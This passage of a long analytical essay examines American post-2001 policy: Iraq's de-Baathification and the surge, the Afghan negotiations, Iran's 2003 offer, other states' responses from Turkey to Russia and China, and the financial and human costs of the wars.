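Officials expected the orders to make enemies. The CIA's station chief in Baghdad warned Bremer that the purge would drive 30,000 to 50,000 Baathists underground by nightfall. Soon after Order 1, Bremer and Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser agreed that the two measures would create "a new reservoir of angry men" and that the occupiers needed more patrols. Two former British ambassadors told the Iraq Inquiry that Sunnis felt the purge fell disproportionately on them. The Inquiry concluded that in 2007 the purge was still a major Sunni grievance and was still helping to sustain the insurgency.

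This evidence does not show how many of the dismissed men took up arms. Iraqis already had other grievances before the orders, including that American soldiers had killed demonstrators in Falluja in late April. After former soldiers protested, the occupation authority began paying them stipends that summer, so poverty alone cannot explain why some of them fought. The orders probably gave the insurgents more recruits and better officers, but it seems likely that some insurgency would have occurred without the orders.

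Bremer's main defence of Order 2 was that there was no army left to disband. Its soldiers had gone home, and looters had wrecked many of its bases. But American aircraft had dropped leaflets telling Iraqi soldiers not to fight and promising that they could join the new army. By mid-May 137,000 had registered to come back, according to Pfiffner, and intelligence estimates suggested that most of the army could return within two weeks. Many probably registered because of a $20 payment, so the figure does not show how many would have been willing to fight insurgents. Still, the United States could have called the soldiers back instead of telling them that they had no future in the army they had served.

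A more serious objection is that many Iraqis wanted the purge. Saddam's army had gassed Kurdish villages and crushed the uprisings of 1991. The occupiers consulted a group of Iraqi politicians, and all but Ayad Allawi favoured banning the top four ranks of the Baath Party. The Iraq Inquiry reports that on 16 May some of them asked Bremer to include the army and security services. In a poll that August, more than 94 per cent of Iraqis said that all or some Baathists should leave office, though this figure combines people who wanted a few leaders gone with people who wanted everyone out.

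Keeping Saddam's officials and officers might have alienated Shi'ite and Kurdish parties that represented most of the population, but Bremer had intermediate options. The Iraq Inquiry thought that removing only the top three ranks of the Ba'ath Party could have been far less damaging, and Bremer could have combined that with Franks's method of vetting people while they worked.

The purge also became harder to reverse over time. In December 2003 Bremer handed control of it to the Iraqi Governing Council, a body of Iraqi politicians that included many of Saddam's old opponents. Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, said that when the British and Americans later tried to soften the policy, Shi'ite politicians were very reluctant to agree. They had suffered under the party, and its members were also their political rivals.

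### Afghanistan, from Bonn to Doha

From 27 November to 5 December 2001, four Afghan groups met near Bonn under United Nations chairmanship to choose an interim government. The strongest was the Northern Alliance, whose troops had just taken Kabul. The others represented exiles, including supporters of the former king. No Taliban delegation attended. The conference chose Hamid Karzai, who was then near Kandahar with American special forces, to lead the interim government.

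Karzai was already negotiating with Taliban leaders over Kandahar. On 6 December he announced that they would surrender the city and their weapons in return for an amnesty. The reported terms would have let their leader, Mullah Omar, live in the area "in dignity". Rumsfeld said the same day that such an arrangement for Omar would be unacceptable. The Taliban abandoned Kandahar the next day, and Omar disappeared. Wakil Ahmad Muttawakil, the former Taliban foreign minister, gave himself up early in 2002. The Americans held him for more than a year, which may have discouraged other Taliban who were thinking of surrendering.

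The United States reached an agreement with the Taliban eighteen years later, in Doha on 29 February 2020. Zalmay Khalilzad, who had worked on the 1992 Defense Planning Guidance, signed it for Washington.

| | Reported terms, December 2001 | Doha agreement, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taliban's military position | About to lose Kandahar | Strong in much of the countryside |
| What they offered | To give up Kandahar and their weapons | To keep al-Qaeda and others from threatening the United States from Afghanistan, and to start talks with other Afghans |
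| What they would receive | An amnesty; the terms for Omar were in dispute | The departure of all foreign troops within fourteen months, the release of up to 5,000 prisoners, and steps towards lifting sanctions |

On these terms, the United States conceded far more in 2020 than the Taliban had asked for in 2001. The comparison is fair only if the earlier offer was genuine. Omar never publicly accepted it, and his commanders may have wanted time to escape. Even a sincere leader might have failed to keep every fighter at home, or to stop Pakistan from sheltering those who fought on. Lakhdar Brahimi, who chaired the Bonn conference, later called the Taliban's absence an "original sin", but he admitted they might have refused an invitation.

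An invitation would also have been morally and politically difficult. The Taliban had massacred civilians, shut women out of schools and most work, and sheltered the men who attacked New York and Washington less than three months earlier. Few American politicians could have defended an amnesty for Omar. But an offer limited to lower-ranking commanders would have been easier to defend, and it could have shown how many of them wanted to stop fighting.

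The Doha agreement also excluded the Afghan government, an important party. The government had to release most of the prisoners to be exchanged, although it had not signed the agreement, and the Taliban could keep fighting it while the Americans prepared to leave. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 without ever agreeing to share power. Including a party in negotiations does little to restrain it if it expects to win everything by waiting.

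### Iran's proposal of 2003

Iran had not lost a war to the United States, but it shared long borders with Afghanistan and Iraq and could easily cause trouble in either. It could also help, and James Dobbins, the American envoy at Bonn, credited the Iranian diplomat Javad Zarif with persuading the Northern Alliance to accept fewer ministries. Within two months of the conference, Bush placed Iran in his "axis of evil".

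In early May 2003, weeks after Baghdad fell, Tim Guldimann, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, sent Washington a short document setting out a possible bargain with Iran. He represented American interests there because the United States had no embassy. Iran would accept stricter nuclear inspections, act against al-Qaeda, help stabilise Iraq, stop material support for Palestinian armed groups and press the Lebanese group Hezbollah to become a purely political organisation. In return, it wanted an end to sanctions and to attempts to change its government, access to peaceful nuclear technology, and action against an Iranian opposition militia based in Iraq. These were terms to be negotiated rather than immediate Iranian commitments.

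The Bush administration did not reply, and it complained to the Swiss that Guldimann had exceeded his role. Several former American officials have since called this a great missed opportunity. Richard Armitage, then the deputy secretary of state, said the department could not tell which parts of the document came from the Iranians and which from the ambassador. The document was unsigned. Guldimann's covering note claimed that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, agreed with most of it, but his source was an Iranian diplomat who had helped draft it.

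Nobody can say whether Khamenei would have kept such a bargain, but Washington had little to lose by asking him through another channel. Iran's central request was an assurance that the United States would not try to overthrow its government after it cooperated. American threats against Saddam had been weaker because they came without such a promise.

Iran instead armed and trained Shi'ite militias in Iraq. In 2019 the Pentagon blamed Iranian-backed fighters for at least 603 American deaths there between 2003 and 2011. A reply to the Swiss letter might not have prevented this, since Iran also wanted allies in Baghdad and had reason to fear any American army next door. But by rejecting contact, the United States gave Iran less reason to hold back.

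### The Sunni Awakening

In the autumn of 2006, Sunni tribesmen in the western province of Anbar turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq and began working with American troops. The movement, which became known as the Awakening, spread across central Iraq in 2007, and many insurgents changed sides. The Americans called these local forces the Sons of Iraq and paid each member $300 a month. By the end of the year they had about 100,000 members.

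Bush's surge of about 30,000 additional soldiers took place at the same time, as did a shift from large bases to small posts and foot patrols among the population. Monthly civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to around 500 in December. In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro used military records of 193,264 violent incidents and interviews with seventy officers to test whether the surge, the Awakening or the combination was responsible.

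They first asked whether the Awakening could have succeeded without the surge. Sunni groups had tried to change sides at least four times between 2004 and early 2006:

- **Albu Nimr tribe, 2004:** about a dozen American special forces soldiers supported it. Al-Qaeda killed many of the tribesmen, and the alliance collapsed.
- **Hamza Brigade, spring 2005:** it asked for American help and got little. By September al-Qaeda had driven it out of its home town.
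- **Desert Protectors, autumn 2005:** about a third of them resigned when they had to serve away from home.
- **Anbar People's Council, from November 2005:** a bomb killed seventy people at a police recruitment drive, and al-Qaeda murdered nearly half the founding elders within weeks.

At least three of the four earlier Sunni attempts to change sides in Iraq failed mainly because nobody protected the groups involved. Biddle and colleagues conclude that the Awakening survived because American troops protected its members.

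They then asked whether the surge could have succeeded without the Awakening. In the 38 areas where they knew when the local Sons of Iraq began work, they compared the trend in violence over the three months before that date with the trend over the three months after. The table gives average monthly changes in violence as a percentage of the level in each area's worst month.

| Areas | Number | Better trend afterwards | Change before | Change after |
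|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 63% | −2.5 | −5.8 |
| Baghdad and Anbar | 24 | 71% | −1.9 | −7.0 |
| Sons of Iraq formed before August 2007 | 18 | 78% | +1.5 | −8.6 |
| Violence still rising when they formed | 19 | 100% | +7.1 | −9.8 |

The trend in violence improved in 24 of the 38 areas, as one would expect if the surge needed the Awakening. Biddle and colleagues considered 11 of the other areas ambiguous and thought only three clearly supported the view that the surge alone reduced violence. They estimated that if violence had kept falling at the earlier rate, it would have been no lower in July 2008, when the last surge brigade left, than in mid-2006.

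The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because steeply rising violence often falls back on its own. But Biddle and colleagues also found the improvement across all 38 areas when they varied the period from one to twelve months. *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, by Minkov and Tikuisis, analysed the same kind of incident records and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. If so, the reinforcements deserve less of the credit, though the change in the Sunni insurgency could still explain much of the decline.

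Paying 100,000 men $300 a month costs $360 million a year. At the pre-war estimate of about $230,000 per soldier per year, 30,000 more American troops would cost nearly twenty times as much. The payments made the soldiers far more effective, because former insurgents knew their old comrades' names, safe houses and bomb workshops, which the Americans had struggled to discover. The men still needed the soldiers, since earlier groups had died without protection.

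The Awakening only partly reversed the exclusion of Sunnis. The Sons of Iraq signed contracts with American officers, not with the Shi'ite-led government in Baghdad, and many of their leaders wanted the Americans to keep Iraqi troops away. When the government took over the programme, it agreed to give about a fifth of the men places in the army and police and to find civilian work for the rest, but it moved slowly and arrested some of their leaders. The United States could pay and protect the men while it was there, but it could not make the government accept them. By the time Islamic State attacked Mosul in 2014, many Sunnis again saw the government as an enemy.

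### Whether imposed regime change produces democracy

*Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes's study of seventy twentieth-century cases in which foreigners overthrew a government, found that sponsoring elections and building democratic institutions tended to work only in countries that were already fairly rich, socially homogeneous and experienced with representative government. Elsewhere, a conqueror could not count on elections to eventually give every group a stake in the new order.

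The Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* reports that countries where foreigners imposed regime change made little democratic progress on average compared with similar countries that foreigners had left alone. American interventions did no better than those of other democracies. Replacing a leader while keeping his institutions was the least promising method, because the new ruler often had few supporters at home and did not want to risk an election. Regime change succeeded in West Germany and Japan after 1945, but both already had industrial economies and little ethnic division. In France, Belgium and the Netherlands, the Allies restored democracies that Germany had interrupted.

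Downes also linked regime change to violence. In an essay quoted in Washington Monthly's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (2011), he argued that it "inevitably privileges some individuals or groups and alienates others", and that the intervening state usually knows little about local politics. According to Bunk History's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, more than 40 per cent of countries where outsiders imposed a new regime had a civil war within ten years. Some of those wars might have happened anyway, since stable countries rarely attract such interventions. In *Catastrophic Success* (2023), a book covering two centuries, Downes still concluded that regime change makes civil war more likely.

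These findings limit how much anyone can blame on Bremer. Iraq in 2003 was ethnically and religiously divided, and few living Iraqis had experienced representative government, so it was a poor candidate for democracy even before his orders. Purging fewer people and recalling the army might have kept the insurgency smaller but would not have removed those obstacles.

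## How other states responded

The United States also needed United Nations votes, bases, money and restraint from governments it had not defeated. William Wohlforth predicted in 1999 that most states would side with a leader so far ahead, and most did. But France, Germany and Turkey, all allies, refused to help invade Iraq. North Korea built nuclear weapons, Russia turned hostile, and China bought weapons suited to sinking American ships.

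### Pape's case for soft balancing

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state becomes much stronger than the rest, the others will arm or ally against it. No such alliance formed after 1991. The political scientist T. V. Paul explained in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005) that countries such as China, France and Russia did not fear for their existence as sovereign states.

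Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that major powers had begun to resist the United States by diplomatic, legal and economic means instead of arms and alliances. This "soft balancing" tries to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without directly challenging American forces. Pape blamed the Bush administration's claim that it could conquer countries that posed no observable threat, and do so without international support. He expected this claim to change how other major states saw American power, and warned that soft balancing could eventually lead to military balancing. He recommended that the United States give up preventive war as a general policy and judge each use of force by its costs and benefits.

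In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council unanimously warned Iraq of "serious consequences" if it did not disarm. The following February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution to clear the way for war. France threatened a veto, Russia and Germany also opposed it, and the sponsors could not find the nine votes they needed. They gave up on 17 March, and the American-led invasion began within days. Without the Council's approval, the United States paid for most of the war itself, unlike in the 1991 Gulf War.

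### The Turkish vote

American planners wanted to attack Iraq from the north as well as the south, which meant moving an army through Turkey. *Iraq* (Migdalovitz, 2003), a report for the US Congress, describes a proposed deal in which Turkey would host 62,000 American troops, 255 warplanes and 65 helicopters for six months. In return, Turkey would get $6 billion in aid, part of which it could use to back $24 billion in cheaper loans.

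On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted on the deployment, with 264 in favour, 250 against and 19 abstaining. The motion failed by three votes because Turkish rules required a majority of everyone present, which was 267. The governing party had let its members vote as they liked, and 99 of them voted no.

About 95 per cent of Turks opposed the war, according to Turkey's ambassador in Washington. They remembered the refugees and lost trade of 1991 and feared that Iraq's Kurds would set up their own state. The generals declined to support the motion before the vote, perhaps because they were happy to let a party they distrusted take the blame. Yaşar Yakış, the foreign minister during the negotiations, later admitted that his government had misjudged its bargaining position. It had assumed that the Americans could not manage without Turkey and that holding out would improve the offer.

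Turkey's president, Ahmet Necdet Sezer, objected on legal grounds. He said the constitution required "international legitimacy" before foreign troops could deploy, and that this would take a new United Nations resolution. His argument is good evidence for part of Pape's case, because it shows how resistance at the United Nations could make it harder for other governments to cooperate. The margin was three votes, so almost any of these reasons could have been decisive.

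The vote removed the heavy northern attack from the invasion plan. The 4th Infantry Division had about 17,500 soldiers, and about 40 ships carrying its equipment had to sail to Kuwait through the Suez Canal, according to NNBW's *Pentagon abandons Turkey option for routing heavy armored force into northern Iraq*. The division entered Iraq only after Baghdad had fallen. The Pentagon instead sent a much lighter force from the 173rd Airborne Brigade, the Utah broadcaster KSL reported, to join the special forces and Kurdish fighters already in the north. In a briefing published by the defence industry association NDIA, the special operations task force claimed that it disrupted and defeated three Iraqi corps and captured two major urban areas, though many of the soldiers in those corps had gone home.

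Turkey's refusal to let a U.S. division invade Iraq from its territory did not save Saddam Hussein, but Donald Rumsfeld thought it had helped the insurgents. In the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Chief Reflects on Invasion Regrets*, he says that an attack from the north would have caught or killed more of the regime's supporters and made the insurgency less intense. This is plausible, since the division would have approached Saddam's home region during the fighting. It also shifted blame away from Rumsfeld, who had insisted on a small invasion force. But an earlier arrival would not have stopped Paul Bremer from dismissing the Iraqi army in May, and when the division did occupy the area around Tikrit, it had trouble winning local cooperation.

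### Balancing or ordinary disagreement

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, replied that Pape and others had mistaken ordinary politics for resistance to American power. A government may obstruct Washington because it wants money, has a problem in its own region, needs votes at home or thinks a policy is foolish. Allies did this during the Cold War too, as when France left NATO's military command in the 1960s and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam. Brooks and Wohlforth thought the term soft balancing should apply only if a state was trying to make itself safer from American power and would have behaved differently had the United States been weaker.

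German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was heading for defeat in the 2002 election until Dick Cheney called for preventive war against Iraq in an August speech. One of Schröder's campaign staff called the speech "the miracle". Schröder then ran against the war and said he would refuse to support it even if the Security Council approved. Russia had commercial reasons to keep Saddam in place, including an oil contract worth about $12 billion and $8 billion of Iraqi debt. Vladimir Putin joined the opposition only after French President Jacques Chirac convinced him that France and Germany would lead it, which made defying Washington much less risky for Russia.

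France is the best evidence for Pape's claim that states balanced against the United States, because Chirac openly said he wanted a "multipolar world". But France first prepared to take part in the Iraq war, readying an aircraft carrier and discussing a contribution of 15,000 soldiers with the American command. In January 2003 Chirac learned that Bush would invade whatever the inspectors found. French officials then urged the Americans not to seek a second resolution, and offered to voice disapproval but otherwise stand aside. The Bush administration refused because Tony Blair needed the resolution for political reasons in Britain. France had therefore tried to avoid the public confrontation that Pape cites as balancing.

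Brooks and Wohlforth suggest two tests for telling balancing from an ordinary dispute. The first is whether a policy would reduce American power or only express displeasure. The second is what a government would give up for it, since a leader who wants to restrain the United States should sometimes sacrifice trade, money or good relations. By these standards, there was little balancing over Iraq. France and Germany opposed the war but let American military aircraft fly over their territory on the way to it. In May 2003 both voted, along with Russia, for a Security Council resolution that recognised the occupation authorities.

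Sacrifice may be too strict a test of soft balancing. Pape argues that states choose mild methods because openly opposing the United States is dangerous, so he would not expect them to sacrifice much. Better evidence would be confidential records in which officials discussed the danger of American power itself, or a government that kept obstructing Washington on unrelated matters after the original dispute had ended.

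*Soft Balancing in the Americas*, by Friedman and Long, describes a clearer case of soft balancing. In the early twentieth century, Latin American states tried to establish international norms against military intervention because the United States kept sending troops into their region and they had reason to think they might be next. France and Germany had no such fear in 2003, and both soon tried to repair relations with Bush.

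Brooks and Wohlforth better explain why governments opposed the war. The explanation matters for forecasting because a dispute over one policy should fade when the policy changes, while fear of American power could grow into an alliance against the United States. But whatever the governments' motives, the United States lost a northern front and a good deal of money. Brooks and Wohlforth favoured American restraint, but they thought Washington would have to choose it for its own long-term benefit because other powers would not force it to.

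### What North Korea said it learned from Libya

A United Nations vote offered little protection to a government that the United States threatened, and Monteiro expected some of these governments to seek nuclear weapons instead. Libya is the example other governments cite most often.

Muammar Gaddafi had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s. He opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, and in October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. That December he agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American officials removed the nuclear equipment, Washington lifted most sanctions, and the Bush administration recommended that North Korea and Iran do the same as Libya.

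In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces advanced on rebels in Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO aircraft then helped the rebels, who overthrew Gaddafi and killed him in October. Moscow and Beijing complained that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians as permission to change a government, and they later vetoed several resolutions on Syria.

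Days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". In 2016, after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, its state media said Saddam and Gaddafi had been destroyed after giving up their programmes. When John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials threatened to call off a planned summit, and Trump disowned the idea.

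North Korea's nuclear programme went back to the 1980s. The country withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so the 2011 intervention in Libya cannot have been its reason for wanting the bomb. The invasion of Iraq might have encouraged it to continue after 2003.

Gaddafi's fall in Libya could still have made North Korea less willing to bargain. In 2005 Pyongyang had promised in principle to abandon all its nuclear weapons. From 2012 it declared itself a nuclear state in its constitution and began saying that it would not trade the weapons away. But Kim Jong Un's succession after his father's death in December 2011, or improvements in the weapons, could also explain the change. In February 2012, four months after Gaddafi's death, North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear tests and enrichment at its main site in return for food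 aid. The deal collapsed within weeks, when North Korea announced a satellite launch, but the government would hardly have agreed to it if it had concluded from Libya that all nuclear bargains were traps.

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi in March 2011 for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. Yet Iran accepted strict limits on its own programme in a 2015 agreement, though unlike Gaddafi it kept some enrichment. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018 and bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026, which gives any government considering disarmament a more recent reason for doubt than Libya.

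North Korea's account of the Libyan lesson is also too simple. Libya was years from having a bomb in 2003, and much of its equipment was still in crates. The bargain had lasted more than seven years when Libyans rose against Gaddafi. Even so, his fall made American assurances harder to believe, and the leaders who approved the 2011 intervention gave little public sign of having considered that risk. North Korea mostly used Libya to justify a policy it already had. The greater damage was probably to American diplomacy, which lost its best example of a ruler who had disarmed and stayed in power.

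### Russia from Kosovo to Bucharest

Russian leaders objected to many American and NATO decisions after the Cold War, but their responses varied a good deal.

| Date | Western decision | Russian response |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | NATO bombs Serbia without Security Council approval | Russia suspends cooperation with NATO and rushes troops to Pristina airport, but presses Serbia to accept terms and joins the peacekeeping force |
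| December 2001 | The United States announces its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences | Putin calls it a mistake but no threat to Russia, and signs a new arms treaty in May 2002 |
| March 2004 | Seven countries join NATO, including the three Baltic states | Russia complains but takes few countermeasures |
| February 2008 | The United States recognises Kosovo's independence | Russia refuses to, and later cites Kosovo to defend annexing Crimea |
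| April 2008 | NATO declares at Bucharest that Ukraine and Georgia will become members | Putin warns against it, and Russia goes to war with Georgia in August |

Putin brought these complaints together in a speech in Munich on 10 February 2007. He described a unipolar world as having "one master, one sovereign", accused the United States of almost unrestrained use of force, and called NATO's enlargement a serious provocation. Fourteen months later, at the Bucharest summit, Bush wanted to offer Ukraine and Georgia a formal plan for joining the alliance. Germany and France refused, partly because of Russia. The allies compromised by promising both countries membership without a plan or a date. This gave Moscow a threat to act against without guaranteeing that anyone would defend Ukraine or Georgia.

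The historian Mary Sarotte argues in *Not One Inch* (2021) that the way Washington enlarged NATO helped turn Russia hostile. She does not think enlargement was wrong in itself, since Central European countries had good reasons to want protection and the right to seek it. In 1994 the United States launched the Partnership for Peace, a looser arrangement open to Russia and Ukraine as well as Poland. It would have let countries move towards membership gradually without drawing a new line across Europe. The Clinton administration soon favoured faster enlargement with full guarantees for some countries, which left Ukraine outside. Sarotte also blames Russian decisions, including Boris Yeltsin's shelling of parliament in 1993 and his war in Chechnya, for ruining the chance of a lasting partnership.

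"What Putin Fears Most" (2022), by Robert Person and Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, argues that Putin feared democracy more than NATO. Protesters overthrew governments in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004, and a successful democracy next door might have encouraged Russians to do the same. On this view, Putin used NATO as an excuse for hostility that came mainly from the nature of his rule.

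The chronology gives some support to the view that American decisions alone did not drive Russian policy. The loss of the missile treaty did less harm than it should have if they had. Brooks and Wohlforth note that Putin had recently given way on the treaty and NATO's growth, and that he kept cooperating on intelligence and Afghanistan while he opposed the invasion of Iraq. Relations worsened more clearly after the Ukrainian revolution of 2004. They then improved under President Dmitry Medvedev, who signed another arms treaty in 2010 and let the Libya resolution through. When Finland joined NATO in 2023 and more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, Moscow was moving troops away from the area to fight in Ukraine.

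Russian objections to American policy predated Putin and were widely shared. Yeltsin, whom Washington regarded as a democrat, had been furious over Kosovo and had opposed NATO enlargement. In February 2008 William Burns, then the American ambassador to Russia, warned Condoleezza Rice that Ukrainian membership of NATO was "the brightest of all redlines for the Russian elite (not just Putin)". By then Russian leaders were also better able to act on their objections. Oil had risen from little more than $10 a barrel in late 1998 to over $100 in 2008, so a government that had defaulted on its debts could afford to rearm.

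A richer Russia would probably have tried to dominate its neighbours under most leaders, and Putin's fear of democracy made a settlement with a westward-looking Ukraine harder. American conduct added a grievance that much of the Russian elite shared, and it gave Moscow precedents to cite. The clearest American mistake looks like the promise at NATO's 2008 Bucharest summit that Ukraine and Georgia would eventually become members. William Burns, the US ambassador in Moscow, had described the danger two months earlier, and the alliance accepted it without agreeing to protect either country. None of this made Russia's later invasions of Ukraine inevitable, and Putin is responsible for ordering them.

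### How China prepared for American intervention

Chinese officers watched with alarm during the 1991 Gulf War as Iraq's large army with Soviet-style equipment, much like their own, collapsed in weeks. In January 1993 China's leader, Jiang Zemin, approved a new military strategy of preparing for local wars under "high-technology conditions". When Clinton sent the two carrier groups towards Taiwan three years later, China could do little about them.

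Chinese analysts saw in the Kosovo war that precise bombing could wreck a country's power and transport, but also that Serbian troops survived by moving, hiding and using decoys. China's military changed its training to focus on shooting down stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and helicopters, and on protecting itself from precision strikes, jamming and surveillance. On 7 May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington apologised and blamed faulty targeting information, but many Chinese did not believe it was an accident. Beijing then put more money into advanced weapons.

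China bought submarines, destroyers, fighters and air-defence missiles from Russia and built large numbers of its own missiles to strike bases and ships, rather than trying to match the American navy ship for ship. The DF-21D is a ballistic missile meant to hit an aircraft carrier roughly 1,500 kilometres away, and by the end of 2010 American commanders thought an early version was ready for use. American planners call such a force "anti-access" because it is supposed to make the United States hesitate to send ships and aircraft near China. In Barry Posen's terms, China was pushing the contested zone outwards, from a few hundred kilometres off its coast to well over a thousand.

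Brooks and Wohlforth accept that Russia's arms sales to China shifted military power away from the United States, but they think Russia's main motive was to save its arms industry. Orders from Russia's own forces had collapsed after 1991, and by 2000 only a fifth of their weapons were modern. Russia also tended to sell India better weapons than it sold China, which would be an odd choice if it had mainly wanted to strengthen China against Washington.

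Military budgets help to separate the effects of American conduct from those of China's own growth. By SIPRI's estimates, China has spent about 2 per cent of its output on the military, or slightly less, for most of the period since the late 1990s. The enormous rise in its military budget therefore came almost entirely from economic growth. If fear of the United States had been the main cause, the military's share of output would probably have risen too.

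American wars influenced which weapons China bought. Chinese officers had learned from the wars in Iraq and Serbia which American methods they had to disrupt, and they had a specific target after the United States sent aircraft carriers toward Taiwan in 1996. But China had claimed Taiwan long before 1991, and the Soviet collapse had removed the threat on its northern border, so it could concentrate on the coast. A more restrained United States would probably still have faced Chinese missiles in the western Pacific, perhaps some years later, unless it had also been willing to stop protecting Taiwan.

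## What overreach cost and whether it ended American primacy

The United States borrowed to fight its wars after 2001, and it will be paying for veterans' care for decades. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, estimates that the country spent $1.79 trillion on the wars in Iraq and Syria from 2003 to 2023 and took on another $1.1 trillion in obligations to veterans. The project puts the total for all the wars that followed the September 11 attacks at more than $8 trillion. The White House did not forecast costs on this scale in 2002. Whether the wars also ended American primacy is a separate question, because a rich country can waste a great deal of money and remain the richest.

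### Why the totals differ

In 2021, Neta Crawford, one of the project's directors, published a breakdown of the $8 trillion. The entries below are rounded, so they add up to slightly more than the total.

| Cost of the post-2001 wars | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Pentagon war appropriations | 2.1 |
| State Department war appropriations | 0.2 |
| Interest on war borrowing | 1.1 |
| Additions to the Pentagon's ordinary budget | 0.9 |
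| Homeland security | 1.1 |
| Veterans' care to 2021 | 0.5 |
| Veterans' care, 2022–2050 | 2.2 |
| Total | 8.0 |

Direct war appropriations, the figure policymakers often cite, account for less than a third of the total, according to Brown University. The other costs are harder to attribute to the wars. The United States would have spent much of the homeland security money after September 11 even without invading Iraq, and Crawford had to judge how much of the growth in the Pentagon's ordinary budget the wars caused.

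Bilmes (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of United States Care for Veterans*, expects care for the veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan to reach $2.2 trillion to $2.5 trillion by 2050, most of it still unpaid. Veterans need more treatment as they age, so much of the cost comes long after a war ends. American disability payments to veterans of the First World War, for example, peaked in 1969. Crawford's two entries for veterans add up to slightly more than Bilmes's upper figure, which is a reason to treat the $8 trillion total as approximate.

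The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on spending, published much lower estimates in October 2007. It projected that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and related operations would cost between $1.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion through 2017, depending on how quickly the troops came home. Interest raised the upper figure to $2.4 trillion. The projection counted only federal spending and left out most of the veterans' care, which would fall due after 2017.

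In *The Three Trillion Dollar War* (2008), Linda Bilmes and the economist Joseph Stiglitz put the cost of the Iraq war to the United States as a whole at about $3 trillion, which they called a conservative estimate. When a soldier died, the government paid the family about $500,000, but federal regulators valued a life at roughly $7 million, so Bilmes and Stiglitz counted the difference as a loss to society. They also blamed the war for $5 to $10 of the price of each barrel of oil. That is the most doubtful part of their estimate, because Chinese demand was also driving up the price.

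Costs of War leaves out such losses to the economy. Its figure for Iraq and Syria also omits future interest, state and local spending, and whatever else the country could have done with the money. The estimates therefore differ mostly because they measure different things, and readers have to choose the one that fits their purpose.

The $8 trillion figure is too broad for judging whether the Iraq war was overreach, since it includes Afghanistan and domestic security. The narrowest count, appropriations, is probably the fairest to the Bush administration because it is closest to what officials forecast. Congress had appropriated roughly $800 billion for Iraq by 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is at least thirteen times the White House's pre-war estimate, even without interest or veterans' care.

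### Whether the wars bankrupted American power

In a video released days before the 2004 presidential election, Osama bin Laden said that al-Qaeda was bleeding America to the point of bankruptcy. Some American critics of the wars have since made similar claims about the national debt.

The $1.79 trillion for Iraq and Syria comes to about $90 billion a year over twenty years. American output averaged about $17 trillion a year over that period, so the wars cost roughly half of 1 per cent of output. Including the obligations to veterans raises this to a little over 0.8 per cent. Crawford's total for all the post-2001 wars, excluding future veterans' care, is $5.8 trillion, or about 1.7 per cent of output a year.

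No single year of war spending was ruinous. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2010 that the Iraq war cost 1 per cent of American output in 2008, its most expensive year. The Vietnam War had cost 2.3 per cent in 1968, the Korean War 4.2 per cent in 1952 and the Second World War almost 36 per cent in 1945.

Federal debt held by the public rose by about $19 trillion between 2001 and 2021. War appropriations and the interest on them were equal to about 18 per cent of that increase, and Crawford's $5.8 trillion total to about 31 per cent. Unlike earlier wartime governments, the Bush administration cut taxes. Most of the new debt had causes other than war spending, including the tax cuts, the recession after 2008 and the pandemic.

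In *Don't Come Home, America*, an article from the winter of 2012–13, Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth reviewed the research on whether military spending slows economic growth and found no accepted evidence that it does at American levels. They allowed that this finding would not apply to a country that spent 20 to 25 per cent of its output on the military for decades, as the Soviet Union did. They also found no established research that traced the 2007–09 financial crisis to American security commitments. The United States did not face a coalition of other great powers, as Paul Kennedy's overstretched empires had.

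So the wars did not bankrupt the United States, and it could have afforded to fight them for longer, which fits the distinction between overreach and overstretch. That does not mean the money was well spent. The $90 billion a year, half a per cent of output, was large by the standards of other government spending. It was more than twice what Washington typically spent in those years on the National Institutes of Health, its main agency for medical research.

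### What the money leaves out

Most of the people who died in these wars were not American. The Intercept (2021) reported the project's estimate that 897,000 to 929,000 people had died by then. The estimate included 387,000 civilians, 301,000 opposition fighters and 207,000 members of national armies and police forces, many of whom fought on the American side. The rest were mainly American and allied troops and contractors. About 7,000 were American service members, less than 1 per cent of the total, so officials who judged the wars by American casualties were considering only a small share of the deaths.

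By 2023 the estimate had risen to more than 940,000, including over 432,000 civilians, according to Costs of War's *Human*. It also estimates that another 3.6 million to 3.8 million people died because the wars wrecked hospitals, water supplies and economies. This second figure is far less certain because nobody has counted these deaths. Researchers assumed four indirect deaths for each direct one, a ratio they took from studies of other conflicts. The project also estimates that the wars displaced 38 million people.

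These totals include people killed by every side in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria, Yemen and Pakistan. It would be wrong to attribute all 940,000 deaths to American decisions. Syria's civil war grew out of an uprising against Bashar al-Assad, and his forces and their Russian allies killed a great many people there. The deaths in Iraq are easier to connect to the invasion, although insurgents and militias did much of the killing there too.

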